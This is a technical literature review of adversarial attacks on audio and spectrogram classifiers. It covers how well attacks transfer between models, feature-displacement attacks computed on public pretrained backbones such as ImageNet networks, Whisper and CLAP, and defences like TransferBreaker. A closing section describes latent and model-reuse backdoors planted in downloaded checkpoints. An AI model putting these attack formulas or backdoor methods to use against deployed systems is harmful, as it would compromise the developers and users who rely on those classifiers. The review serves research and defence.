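DoGSpec is one of several attempts to make classifiers more robust by imitating hearing. *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2021) tests a front end modelled on the brain's auditory cortex in a version of the network that detects Amazon Alexa's wake word. The attacks were universal, so one perturbation had to work on many recordings. At the same level of distortion, they were always less effective against the cortical version. The benefit might be smaller against the attacks described above, because the study used audible noise and a universal perturbation is harder to find than one made for a single recording.

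Gradients can pass through an auditory front end. The ResNet50 in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) takes cochleagrams, images made with filters that imitate the inner ear. The researchers made every step differentiable and computed their adversarial examples on the waveform. If a front end contains abrupt steps, an attack may fail only because its gradients are unreliable. Shah and Raj raise this possibility for one of their own features, which sets masked frequencies to zero.

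Neighbouring features can also compete inside the network. *LCANets++* (2023) tests networks whose units inhibit one another, using MFCCs that the attacker altered directly. Using such a layer only at the start did not make the network robust to white-box FGSM, but using several slowed the fall in accuracy as ε grew. In DoGSpec, by contrast, suppression at the front end alone helped, though the two studies differ in their tasks, inputs and attacks.

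Learned front ends replace the fixed filters with ones that the network adjusts during training. *LEAF* (2021) introduces a well-known example that also has automatic volume control in each band. On short spoken commands with added random noise, it kept more of its accuracy than mel filters did. The paper does not test it against adversarial perturbations, and resistance to random noise is a poor guide to resistance against them. *EfficientLEAF* (Schlüter and Gutenbrunner, 2022) matched LEAF's accuracy on six tasks with 3% of the computation, but neither front end was consistently more accurate than fixed mel filters.

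For ImageNet-pretrained classifiers, there is good evidence that the choice of representation affects accuracy and how much computation an attack takes. In the main study, STFT and DWT images gave much better accuracy than MFCCs, and the DWT models took more gradient computations to fool. The evidence that any of the three forces an attacker to make a larger or more audible change is much weaker, and the one fixed-budget test of STFT against DWT found no difference on average. DoGSpec forces a louder perturbation in speech recognition, so it is a reasonable candidate to try with an image network.

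## Attacks made on one classifier and used on another

An attacker who can't get a classifier's weights can train a similar classifier, called a surrogate, compute the attack on it and send the result to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a strict version in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while computing the attack. Carlini and Wagner listed transfer between audio models as an open question in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). Of two later studies of sound classifiers, one found that at most 10% of attacks carried over to another model, but the other reported transfer ratios between 0.48 and 0.77.

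### What the attacker needs

A surrogate must learn roughly the same task as the target, so the attacker needs suitable recordings and the target's list of classes. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that research on image attacks often gives the attacker more than this, such as the target's own training data. Both audio studies also do this, because they trained all their models on the same recordings.

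Attackers without labelled data can train a surrogate by querying the target and using its answers as labels. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) describes such a surrogate for attacking fake-speech detectors. Querying the target means the method no longer meets the strict definition of a transfer attack, but it requires only the target's ordinary output.

For image networks, changing the training data can weaken an attack more than changing the architecture. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time on the detector it was computed on and 89.8% on a detector with a different architecture trained on the same dataset. The success rate fell to 65.1% on a detector with the same architecture trained on a different dataset.

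The front end also affects whether an attack can be used on another classifier. An attacker can feed an altered waveform to any audio classifier, whose own front end converts it into the network's input. An altered spectrogram can be fed only to a classifier that takes the same representation at the same size, unless the attacker first turns it back into sound.

### Why an attack can carry over

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that attacks transfer because models trained on the same task learn similar functions, so a change that misleads one tends to push the others in the same direction. A linear approximation shows how similar the models must be. Suppose the attacker moves the input a distance r in the direction that most quickly lowers the surrogate's lead for the correct label. Let φ be the angle between this direction and the best direction against the target, and let d be the distance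 to the target's decision boundary along its own best direction. The attack fools the target if

r · cos φ > d

DeepFool goes only 2% beyond the surrogate's boundary. If the target's boundary is equally far away, cos φ must exceed 0.98, which means the two directions can differ by at most 11 degrees. A perturbation 30 dB louder has about 32 times the amplitude, so a cosine of 0.03 is enough. Two random directions in a clip of 160,000 samples typically have a cosine of about 0.0025, so even the louder attack needs a little similarity between the models. Large perturbations make the approximation unreliable, and they can also cause errors simply by adding noise.

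### Two conflicting results

Subramanian and colleagues tested the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner waveforms made for each of their five classifiers on the other four. The table gives the percentage that also fooled the second classifier.

| Model tested | Made on VGG13 | Made on CRNN | Made on GCNN | Made on log-mel DenseNet | Made on waveform DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | – | 5.69 | 9.96 | 1.02 | 3.05 |
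| CRNN | 5.89 | – | 6.71 | 0.81 | 2.03 |
| GCNN | 6.30 | 4.88 | – | 1.63 | 2.85 |
| Log-mel DenseNet | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 | – | 0.61 |
| Waveform DenseNet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | – |

The percentages match counts out of 492, or two attacks on each of 246 clips, so only one of the 1,968 attacks made on log-mel models fooled the waveform model.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested transfer between ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Both networks in each pair used the same kind of spectrogram. Each cell gives the ratios for MFCC, STFT and DWT in that order, averaged over attacks and budgets. The paper doesn't specify which network in a pair was the surrogate.

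| Pair of networks | ESC-10 | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, GoogLeNet | 0.672 / 0.713 / 0.761 | 0.644 / 0.661 / 0.755 | 0.627 / 0.611 / 0.714 |
| ResNet-18, AlexNet | 0.568 / 0.641 / 0.774 | 0.519 / 0.609 / 0.732 | 0.677 / 0.710 / 0.713 |
| GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 | 0.693 / 0.637 / 0.646 | 0.630 / 0.578 / 0.507 | 0.634 / 0.563 / 0.723 |
| GoogLeNet, AlexNet | 0.480 / 0.519 / 0.684 | 0.531 / 0.569 / 0.676 | 0.503 / 0.699 / 0.707 |
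| AlexNet, ResNet-18 | 0.491 / 0.540 / 0.633 | 0.523 / 0.551 / 0.614 | 0.577 / 0.703 / 0.705 |
| AlexNet, GoogLeNet | 0.521 / 0.562 / 0.701 | 0.536 / 0.601 / 0.699 | 0.583 / 0.735 / 0.678 |
| Average | 0.571 / 0.602 / 0.700 | 0.564 / 0.595 / 0.664 | 0.600 / 0.670 / 0.707 |

Over all three datasets, the average ratios are 0.58 for MFCC, 0.62 for STFT and 0.69 for DWT. Esmaeilpour and colleagues published the same ratios in their 2020 version, so the 2022 paper does not report a second experiment.

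### What could explain the gap

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect transfer.

| | Subramanian and colleagues | Esmaeilpour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack alters | Waveform | Spectrogram image |
| Size of the change | Smallest the attack could find, about 42 to 56 dB SNR | Varied, with no fixed maximum for FGSM and BIM |
| Attacks | DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner | Those two, FGSM, JSMA and two forms of BIM |
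| Input to the networks | Log-mel for four models, waveform for one | Same representation within each pair |
| Starting weights | No pretraining mentioned | Pretrained, probably on ImageNet |

Part of the gap could come from how the researchers counted errors. Subramanian and colleagues reported rates of zero, so errors the target would have made anyway did not inflate their results. Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such errors, which could matter most for their MFCC models, since these were only about 70% accurate. If the target misclassified 30% of the inputs before any attack, an MFCC ratio of 0.58 would mean that attacks fooled it on about 40% of the rest, still four times Subramanian and colleagues' highest rate.

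An earlier experiment by the same group shows how large this effect can be. *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that a linear support vector machine, a simpler classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, misclassified 66.74% of spectrograms altered to fool AlexNet and GoogLeNet. But it also misclassified 35.49% of unaltered ones. In the other direction, GoogLeNet misclassified 48.6% and AlexNet 46.7% of spectrograms altered to fool support vector machines, compared with normal error rates of 18.85% and 20.85%. Some attacks therefore transfer even between very different kinds of classifier, but fewer than the raw fooling rates suggest.

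The choice of attacks doesn't explain the whole gap either. If DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner had transferred only 10% of the time in Esmaeilpour and colleagues' experiment, and the other four attacks had always transferred, an equal-weight average of the six would be 0.70. But 14 of the 54 ratios are higher. At least for those pairs, the two attacks used in both studies must have transferred more often than they did for Subramanian and colleagues.

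Perturbation size is the best-supported explanation, and Subramanian and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for it. VGG13, CRNN and GCNN all take log-mel input, yet the perturbations made on the waveform DenseNet, which were the loudest, fooled them more often (2.6% of the time on average) than those made on the log-mel DenseNet (1.2%).

The size of the perturbations may also explain why almost none transferred to the waveform DenseNet. Fooling that model directly took perturbations that were, on average, 5 to 14 dB louder than those made on the log-mel models, so most of the transferred ones were probably too quiet to fool it even if they had pointed in exactly the right direction. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer better between models with similar inputs, but given this difference in loudness, the failed transfers don't show that log-mel and waveform models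 have different weaknesses.

The log-mel DenseNet was the easiest model to fool directly, and perturbations made on the other models, especially the waveform DenseNet, were generally larger than needed to fool it. Yet at most 0.61% of them succeeded. Size can't explain this, so most of them must have pointed in the wrong direction.

Research on denoisers, networks that remove noise from speech, also suggests that very quiet attacks transfer badly. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes attacks below the threshold of hearing that did not transfer even between three published versions of one denoiser, Demucs. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study in which audible attacks did transfer between denoisers. Denoisers output sound rather than a label, so the comparison with classifiers is indirect.

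Attacks transferred 4.9% to 10.0% of the time among VGG13, CRNN and GCNN, which use identical log-mel settings, and 0.2% to 1.6% of the time between these three and the log-mel DenseNet. However, one team built the first three models and another built the DenseNet, so differences in design and training could also explain the gap. Esmaeilpour and colleagues gave both networks in each pair the same kind of input, so their results can't show whether shared preprocessing affects transfer.

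Different image networks might share a weakness to image changes that no sound could produce. Neither study tests this, because each measured transfer with only one kind of attack, on either the waveform or the image. Koerich and colleagues' experiment falls between the two kinds, since they altered spectrograms and then rebuilt the sound. In the stronger case, the waveform network lost a net 64% of its correct answers, close to Esmaeilpour and colleagues' ratios, although it had never been given a spectrogram.

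Koerich and colleagues' networks started from random weights, so high transfer doesn't require ImageNet pretraining, although ordinary noise may explain part of the drop in accuracy. ImageNet weights could still increase transfer. The three designs in Esmaeilpour and colleagues' study can't share a full set of weights, but they probably all learned from the same photographs before learning from the same sounds. Neither study tests whether this shared pretraining matters by comparing the networks with randomly initialised copies.

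Subramanian and colleagues' data partly separate the effect of perturbation size from that of direction. Comparisons between the studies do not separate the effects of ImageNet weights, image attacks and shared preprocessing. Separating them would require training the same networks from both ImageNet and random weights, attacking both the waveform and the spectrogram at several fixed perturbation sizes, and counting only clips that the target classified correctly before the attack.

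### Harder to attack directly, easier to attack by transfer

Attacks made on DWT models carried over to other models the most, even though DWT models took the most gradient computations to attack directly. The DWT ratio exceeds the STFT ratio in 16 of the 18 comparisons and the MFCC ratio also in 16.

Perturbation size could account for both results. If a DWT model's decision boundary is farther from its inputs, an attack with no limit on perturbation size may make a larger change before it succeeds, and that larger change is more likely to fool another network. Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't report average perturbation sizes, so this is a guess. Alternatively, the networks may learn more similar features from DWT images than from the other two representations.

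The extra computation offers little protection against transfer, because the attacker does it in advance on the surrogate. Esmaeilpour and colleagues recommend MFCCs to developers who want less transfer, but using them would lower the average ratio only from 0.69 to 0.58 and make the classifier considerably less accurate. They didn't test an attack made on one representation against a network that takes another, so the ratios don't apply to an attacker who guesses the wrong front end.

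### Transfer in newer audio models

Recent experiments, mostly with large networks pretrained on speech, show that even strong attacks can fail to transfer between models trained on the same data. *MixedTruth* (2026) describes TruMix, a detector that judges separately whether the speech and the background in a recording are synthetic. The researchers made attacks on WavLM, a speech network they had fine-tuned on the same data as TruMix, and then used them on TruMix. White-box attacks with the same budget succeeded nearly every time, but for two of the target classes only 0.90% of the transferred attacks produced the intended label. The researchers suggest that a surrogate trained mainly on speech doesn't help an attacker change the verdict on background sound. These attacks were targeted, which makes transfer harder than in the two main studies, where any wrong label could count.

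Computing an attack on several surrogates can help, because the perturbation is then less specific to one network. In *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (2023), an attack computed on two ResNets raised a third model's equal error rate to 61.6%, ten points higher than with one ResNet. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), which covers detectors of synthetic singing, finds that the choice of surrogates matters more than their number. Two sizes of WavLM made a poor pair, with 57.10% transfer to a detector from another family. The best pair combined a network pretrained to tell matching sounds from non-matching ones with a network pretrained to predict hidden parts of a recording. Adding a third surrogate helped very little.

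By the same reasoning, an attack computed on several ImageNet networks might work well against another ImageNet network but less well against one pretrained on bird sounds. None of the studies described here tested this.

Kelly and Chockler (2026) tested whether models rely on the same parts of a sound in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*. They reduced each recording to a small set of frequencies from which one model still produced its original label, then ran other models on it. Among five music genre classifiers, the others assigned that label only 20% to 29% of the time on average. Models with the same backbone did not generally agree more often. This fits the low transfer of very quiet attacks, since a small change to frequencies that one model relies on may miss those that another uses. But Kelly and Chockler removed parts of the sound instead of adding adversarial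 noise, and most of their backbones came from speech models.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues' ratios are still the closest evidence for image-pretrained convolutional networks. They suggest that many large spectrogram attacks made on one network will also work on a separately trained one. They don't include a rate for quiet attacks on the sound itself, and the low rates that Subramanian and colleagues found may not apply to networks that started from the same ImageNet training.

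## Attacks built from the public pretrained weights

An attacker may not need to train a surrogate for a classifier built on an ImageNet network, because most of the target can be downloaded. The attacker can compute a perturbation offline on the public backbone, without labelled recordings, the list of classes or any queries to the target. The same method threatens every classifier built on those weights. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) compared the danger to a flaw in a popular software library, which exposes every program that uses the library.

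### Displacing the features

Let g be the public backbone, which turns an input u into a list of features. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise D(g(u + δ), g(u)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i

where D is a distance, such as the ℓ2 norm of the difference. PGD can carry out this search with D in place of the loss. It has to start from a random point within the budget, because the squared distance has a gradient of zero when the two inputs are identical. If the attacker can only supply audio, u is the waveform and g must include a front end.

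The objective contains no labels and no final layer. To see why it can still cause errors, suppose the target's final layer gives class k the score wₖ · h + bₖ, where h is the list of features. If the features move by Δh, the correct class y gains or loses ground against class k by

(w_y − wₖ) · Δh

The attacker doesn't know the weights w, so the features may move in a direction that hardly affects the scores. In a space of 1,536 features, the size of Perch 2.0's embedding, a random displacement typically has only about 1/39 of its length along any given line. It would have to be about 39 times as long as the best-aimed displacement to have the same effect, and half the time it would favor the correct class. The actual disadvantage is probably smaller, because the attack can succeed with any wrong class and the displacements it finds are not random.

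An attacker who has a recording v from another class can target that class more accurately by minimising D(g(u + δ), g(v)). If the features of the altered input matched those of v exactly, the final layer would give both the same scores, however the developer had trained it.

All this holds exactly if the developer froze the backbone, since the target then computes the same features as the public network. Fine-tuning replaces g with a slightly different network g′. For a small δ, the public features move by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. With J′ as the same matrix for the fine-tuned network,

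‖J′δ‖ ≥ ‖Jδ‖ − ‖(J′ − J)δ‖

If the perturbation δ moves the public network's features by 10 units, and fine-tuning has changed the response to δ by 3 units, the fine-tuned network's features still move by at least 7. The attack weakens as the weights move away from the public ones, although ordinary training on clean sounds does nothing to make the network robust to δ. Developers often choose small learning rates to preserve what the backbone has learned, which also tends to preserve the attack.

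### Frozen backbones

The early evidence comes from photographs. Wang and colleagues used the aimed version of the attack, altering one image until its features at layer K, the last layer the developer had frozen, resembled those of an image from another class. They measured the changes with DSSIM, a score for structural differences that tracks human perception better than the ℓ2 norm does. When any wrong label counted as success, they tried several target images and kept the one whose features they could match most closely. Five target images were enough for a high success rate.

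| Task | Public network and its training data | Data for the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face, 2.6 million images of 2,622 people | 65 other people, 90 images each |
| Irises | VGG16, ImageNet | 16,000 images of 1,000 people |
| Traffic signs | VGG16, ImageNet | 39,209 images of 43 signs |
| Flowers | ResNet50, ImageNet | 6,149 images of 102 kinds |

Wang and colleagues found the weakness in all four tasks. Close-ups of irises look little like most ImageNet photographs, so the public network and the new classifier don't need to have similar tasks. The basic attack requires knowing which public network the developer used and which layers stayed frozen, but Wang and colleagues also developed ways to identify the public network with a few queries.

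Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, dispensed with the target image. For each feature i, they searched for an input that minimises

γ(gᵢ(u) − 1000)² + β · Σ_l≠i max(g_l(u), 0)²

which makes feature i enormous and all the others zero or negative. The constants γ and β balance the two terms. A layer that sets negative values to zero then leaves only feature i, so the score for class k is roughly 1,000 times that class's weight on feature i. One class usually wins by a wide margin, and the classifier reports near-certainty.

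Classifiers that recognised five faces using a frozen VGG-Face gave 87.8% of the crafted images some label with more than 99% confidence, compared with 12.6% of photographs of strangers. Any accepted identity may be enough for someone trying to get past a face lock. These inputs aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, though, because the search started from a blank image and could change it without limit.

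Rezaei and Liu repeated the attack on a convolutional network that takes MFCC arrays. The network had learned to recognise spoken digits, and they retrained only its final layer to recognise spoken commands, so its weights came from audio rather than ImageNet. The network labelled 98.2% of the crafted arrays with more than 99% confidence when there were five commands, and 84.2% when there were 15. In a separate test with six commands, increasing the training recordings per command from 50 to 2,000 raised accuracy from 77.6% to 92.0%. The attack's success rate stayed between 95% and 98% because the attack depends mainly on the frozen features.

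This experiment comes closest of these early ones to attacking a spectrogram classifier, but Rezaei and Liu fed the arrays directly to the network instead of producing a sound. The attack also relies on feature values far outside the normal range. In the face network, the largest feature averaged about 24 for real images and never exceeded 47.2. When Rezaei and Liu aimed for a feature value of 50 instead of 1,000, the attack almost never worked. A developer could block it by rejecting inputs with extreme features, at the risk of rejecting some genuine ones.

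In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) used small perturbations to attack a ResNet with frozen ImageNet weights and a new final layer for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker knew nothing about those classes. The attack used the original ImageNet final layer, which comes with the download, to pick an ImageNet category that already scored fairly high for the image. It then ran PGD to raise that score further, rather than to maximise a distance.

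An 80-step attack with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 raised the error rate from 22.1% to 66.2%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it about half as much, to 44.4%. The paper names the network as ResNet50 in one sentence and ResNet18 in another. If the attack was computed on a different network from the target's, the result may understate the risk to a frozen backbone.

Abdelkader and colleagues found that pushing an image towards a likely ImageNet category caused more errors than pushing it towards an unlikely one. The same method could be used on a spectrogram, since an ImageNet network scores every spectrogram for every object category. An attacker could therefore choose a likely category using only the clean spectrogram, even if the category's name means nothing for a sound.

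They also tested how much an attacker loses by ignoring the final layer. They trained several ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and used one to attack another. The attack used the distance from the image's features to the average features of each class instead of the surrogate's scores. At 8 levels, this reduced the target's accuracy to 10.6%, compared with 11.0% for ordinary PGD. The attacker could do without the final layer but still needed labelled images to compute the averages.

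### When the developer retrains the whole backbone

Rezaei and Liu retrained more and more layers of VGG-Face while the attacker kept using the public version. The attack became less effective, but so did the classifier, because there were too few photographs to retrain many layers well. The attack still worked often enough that they rejected this as a defence. In a survey from the same year, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), they nevertheless describe considerably changing the feature extractor as the most effective way to prevent such attacks. The two conclusions are compatible if fine-tuning on a small dataset changes the features too little to prevent the attack.

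A larger test came with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a list of features for each patch at every layer. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, displaced the features by minimising their average cosine similarity at layer k:

(1/T) · Σₜ cos(gᵏ(u)ₜ, gᵏ(u + δ)ₜ)

where t runs over the T feature lists. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two lists, so the attack turns the features rather than lengthening them. The attack starts at the first layer. If the similarity there stays above 0.25, it attacks all the layers from a third of the way up, picks the four that turned furthest and attacks those again.

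The tests of the attack covered ten image datasets and allowed pixel changes of up to 10 levels out of 255. All the public models were pretrained on ImageNet, but by different methods: AugReg uses the labels, MAE reconstructs hidden patches, and DINO matches different views of one image. LoRA and AdaptFormer keep the public weights fixed and train small added modules. The table gives the average error rate under attack.

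| Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.44% | 95.78% | 95.15% |
| MAE | 94.77% | 95.57% | 94.90% |
| DINO | 88.13% | 94.32% | 95.90% |
| Average | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that keeping the public weights makes a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does. The averages support this, but almost all of the difference comes from the DINO model, mostly on two of the ten datasets. On photographs of house numbers, for example, the attack caused the DINO model to make errors on 37.1% of images after full fine-tuning and 78.0% after LoRA. On average, full fine-tuning gave no protection to the AugReg models, whose training with labels most resembles that of ordinary ImageNet networks.

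These error rates include mistakes that the models would have made without an attack, but those mistakes can't explain averages above 90% for models that normally work well. On CIFAR-10, several results are within one point of 90%, the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer, so the altered images apparently left the models with almost no usable information about the class.

The most vulnerable layers were the first three in MAE, the middle ones in DINO, and the last two of twelve in AugReg. Palanisamy and colleagues found that fine-tuning on sound barely changed the early features of an ImageNet network, so an attacker could target those features in an audio classifier. But if convolutional networks resemble AugReg, the features that are easiest to displace are in the deeper layers, which fine-tuning changes more.

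The starting weights can also make the attack harder. When Zheng and colleagues began with a public model adversarially trained on ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. The two versions had similar accuracy on unaltered images.

### Speech recognisers and their descendants

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) altered recordings to attack four public speech-recognition models, none of which began as an image network. They then tested those recordings on versions of the models fine-tuned on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, each with four passes over about 30 hours of speech.

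The attack changes the waveform using PGD with momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones. It limits each sample's change to about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square level, which keeps the SNR at 27 dB or higher. Nafez and colleagues maximised the public model's transcription loss instead of displacing its features. They could do this because the fine-tuned models do the same task as the public models they were tuned from, unlike a bird classifier built on ImageNet weights.

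The table shows word error rates averaged over the three languages. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words that the model adds.

| Public model | Input | Public model, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked | TransferBreaker, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | Log-mel | 143.4% | 15.6% | 93.4% | 27.5% |
| Whisper Large V3 Turbo | Log-mel | 148.3% | 15.7% | 83.4% | 26.0% |
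| Wav2Vec2 Large XLSR | Waveform | 114.7% | 18.3% | 100.4% | 31.4% |
| MMS 1B | Waveform | 137.4% | 15.9% | 93.1% | 26.4% |
| Average | | 136.0% | 16.4% | 92.6% | 27.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened the attack, but the transcripts were still far from usable. The two Whisper models take log-mel spectrograms, so the perturbation reached them through a front end like those in many audio classifiers. Once fine-tuned, they did only slightly better than the fine-tuned waveform models.

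More fine-tuning data did little to protect the models from attack. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper Medium and Wav2Vec2 on 1,000 hours of speeches from the Polish parliament, testing them along the way. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the word error rate under attack fell by only four or five points, to about 82%, while accuracy on clean speech kept improving. They call the vulnerability fundamental, but they made only one pass through the data, and longer training or a higher learning rate might move the weights further.

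### Training against the public model

TransferBreaker is also the name of the defence that Nafez and colleagues propose. During fine-tuning, the developer computes attacks on the frozen public model, as the attacker would, and trains the new model to transcribe the altered recordings correctly. Ordinary adversarial training computes the attacks on the model's current weights instead. For small perturbations, Nafez and colleagues show that the two methods minimise approximately

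ordinary: L + ε · ‖∇L‖₁

against the public model: L + ε · ∇L · s

where L is the new model's loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the waveform and s holds the signs of the public model's gradient. The ordinary method tries to shrink the whole gradient. The other method reduces only the part that lies along the attacker's likely direction, which is an easier task.

A developer who trains only against the public model remains exposed to an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker can apply the same training to other recordings and compute attacks on the resulting surrogate. TransferBreaker therefore takes half its training attacks from the public model and half from a blend of the public and new models' gradients. The blend starts with the public gradient and ends with equal weights for the two. The full training loss is

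L(f(x), y) + 4 · L(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖²

Here f is the new model, h is its internal features, h₀ is the public model's features and d is the number of features. The last term directly counters feature displacement by keeping the features of an altered recording close to those the public model computes for the clean one.

The defence lowered the average word error rate under attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training. It raised the rate on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%, while ordinary adversarial training raised it to 20.3%.

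Attacks from surrogates trained with the same defence caused more errors than attacks from the public model. Averaged over three of the models in Polish and Portuguese, TransferBreaker's word error rate was 24% under attacks from the public model and 43% under attacks from the surrogate. For models trained only against the public model, the rate under surrogate attacks was 57%. Training on blended attacks therefore helped, but a developer can't rely on the 27.8% figure if the attacker knows which defence is in place.

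Zheng and colleagues tried a similar defence on photographs. After fine-tuning on the team's own attack, three CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly classified between 88% and 95% of attacked images. But two of them were only about 90% accurate on clean images, compared with about 98% for versions trained against a weaker attack. Neither defence has been tested in the ImageNet-to-audio setting. TransferBreaker's transcription loss would also need to be replaced when the new task has different classes, most naturally with feature distance.

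### Systems that share an audio encoder

Torp and colleagues attacked systems that reuse CLAP, a family of public models trained on sounds paired with text. Developers use CLAP's audio encoder, which turns sound into features, in systems that classify, search for or describe recordings. The attacker had four public versions of CLAP and no access to the target systems.

In the perturbation attack, Torp and colleagues used PGD with all four encoders at once to push a recording's features away from their original values and towards those of a chosen class. They limited the change to 0.0025 per sample, which gave average SNRs of 31.6 dB on ESC-50 and 28.1 dB on UrbanSound8K. They also randomly switched off parts of the encoders at each step so that the perturbation would not depend too much on the exact weights.

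They compared this with an attack that creates a new sound. They trained a sound generator on one class, such as dog barks, and steered it towards barks that CLAP would confuse with something else. They kept a sound only if at least one of two unrelated audio models assigned it to the original class with at least 90% confidence. The table gives the share of correct classifications that each attack made wrong.

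| Target system | Its audio encoder | ESC-50: perturbed / new sound | UrbanSound8K: perturbed / new sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 1 | Public CLAP, frozen | 71.2% / 88.0% | 54.9% / 73.3% |
| Pengi | CLAP-pretrained, fully fine-tuned | 49.8% / 86.2% | 50.5% / 71.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Trained separately, no attacked weights | 18.3% / 69.2% | 19.1% / 60.9% |

The perturbations did the most damage to targets that still used the attacked weights and the least to those that shared none of them. On UrbanSound8K, the frozen and fine-tuned systems were almost equally vulnerable. The three systems also differ in design and training, so the table alone can't show how much fine-tuning matters.

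A separate test better isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Torp and colleagues fine-tuned one public encoder for 20 passes through a collection of captioned sounds, using five different random seeds, and retested the same attacks throughout. The attacks that used new sounds still produced the chosen label 82.1% of the time, down from 86.4%, and the perturbations lost only a little of their effect. This was mild fine-tuning, because the learning rate was low (0.00001) and the new task closely resembled the original one.

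The difference between the attacks was largest in searches for sounds by typed description. Torp and colleagues counted how often the attacker's recording appeared among the top ten results for a chosen description in AudioCaps, a collection of captioned recordings. The search used the encoder from Audio Flamingo 2, which shares none of the attacked weights. Perturbed recordings appeared in the top ten 6.1% of the time, and new sounds appeared 52.0% of the time.

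The new sounds have an advantage because the attacker can change everything about them except the class. They suit an attacker who can submit any convincing gunshot or birdsong, but not one who has to disguise a particular recording. Torp and colleagues did not run a systematic listening test, so people may find some of the sounds less convincing than the checks with two audio models suggest. Shared weights appear to matter much more for small perturbations than for new sounds.

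An attacker whose model shares no weights with the target can still make an attack more likely to work by targeting features that different models have in common. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) improved transfer between three speech recognisers by guiding perturbations with low-level features from speech models (*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*).

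### From an ImageNet backbone to a spectrogram classifier

Nobody seems to have published a test in which an attack computed only on a public ImageNet backbone is used against a spectrogram classifier built from those weights. Bassett and colleagues came closest with their simulated submarine detectors, but they computed the gradient through the whole detector, including the final layer, which an outside attacker would not have.

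There is still strong reason for concern when the backbone is frozen, because the public network and the target compute identical features for the same input array, whether it comes from a photograph or a sound. It is uncertain whether a quiet perturbation can move those features far enough, and in a direction that changes the new final layer's output.

The inference is weaker for a fully fine-tuned backbone. The speech recognisers and CLAP encoders were fine-tuned on sound, as before, and for tasks similar to their old ones. Moving an ImageNet network from photographs to spectrograms may change its weights more. Palanisamy and colleagues also trained for 70 passes through the data, compared with four for most of the speech models. Yet the early features in their network barely changed, and Zheng and colleagues' attack worked on image collections quite unlike ImageNet. The weights may therefore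 stay close enough to the original for an attack to transfer, at least in the earlier layers.

The attacker also has to know the front end, which turns sound into the model's input. Whisper and CLAP have standard audio processing that an attacker can copy along with the weights, but ImageNet weights are published with preprocessing steps for photographs, so each developer decides how to turn sound into an image. An attacker who guesses the wrong slice length, number of mel bands or image size may compute a perturbation that changes the wrong parts of that image. The attacker might avoid this by optimising over several plausible front ends, just as attackers optimise over several room recordings when the audio will be played through a loudspeaker.

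Changes to the first layer matter for the same reason. If the developer sums the three colour filters, the attacker can copy that change. But if the developer replaces the filters with random ones and trains them, as Esmaeilpour and colleagues may have done, the attacker's first layer will differ from the developer's. The later layers may still be similar, but the attacker no longer knows which change to the spectrogram will activate them.

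Researchers could test the effect of the inherited weights directly by training several copies of one classifier, some from the ImageNet weights used to build the attack and others from a different set of ImageNet weights for the same architecture. Any additional errors the attack caused in the first group would come from the inherited weights, since both groups share the architecture and the ImageNet photographs.

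### Backdoors in a downloaded checkpoint

A malicious publisher could also train a backdoor into the checkpoint, the file that contains the public weights. A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner of an image, and then gives the answer that the publisher chose. The trigger works because the publisher trained the network to respond to it, whereas an adversarial example requires no tampering with the network.

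Replacing the final layer removes the direct link between the trigger and an output label, so the publisher has to tie the trigger to features deeper inside the network. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduces latent backdoors, which link a trigger to the features of a class that the public model doesn't yet recognise. If a developer later adds that class, the new final layer learns to associate those features with its label, which completes the backdoor. The attack worked on traffic signs, irises and the faces of politicians. Only one of four defences disrupted it, and that defence may have reduced accuracy.

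*Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018) describes malicious pretrained models that work across various system designs and fine-tuning methods. The publisher of such a model needs to know little about the developer's data. One of the systems tested recognises speech. Its network was trained on spoken digits and then retrained on commands, an arrangement that Rezaei and Liu later borrowed. The risk therefore extends beyond photographs, although this network started from audio weights rather than ImageNet weights.

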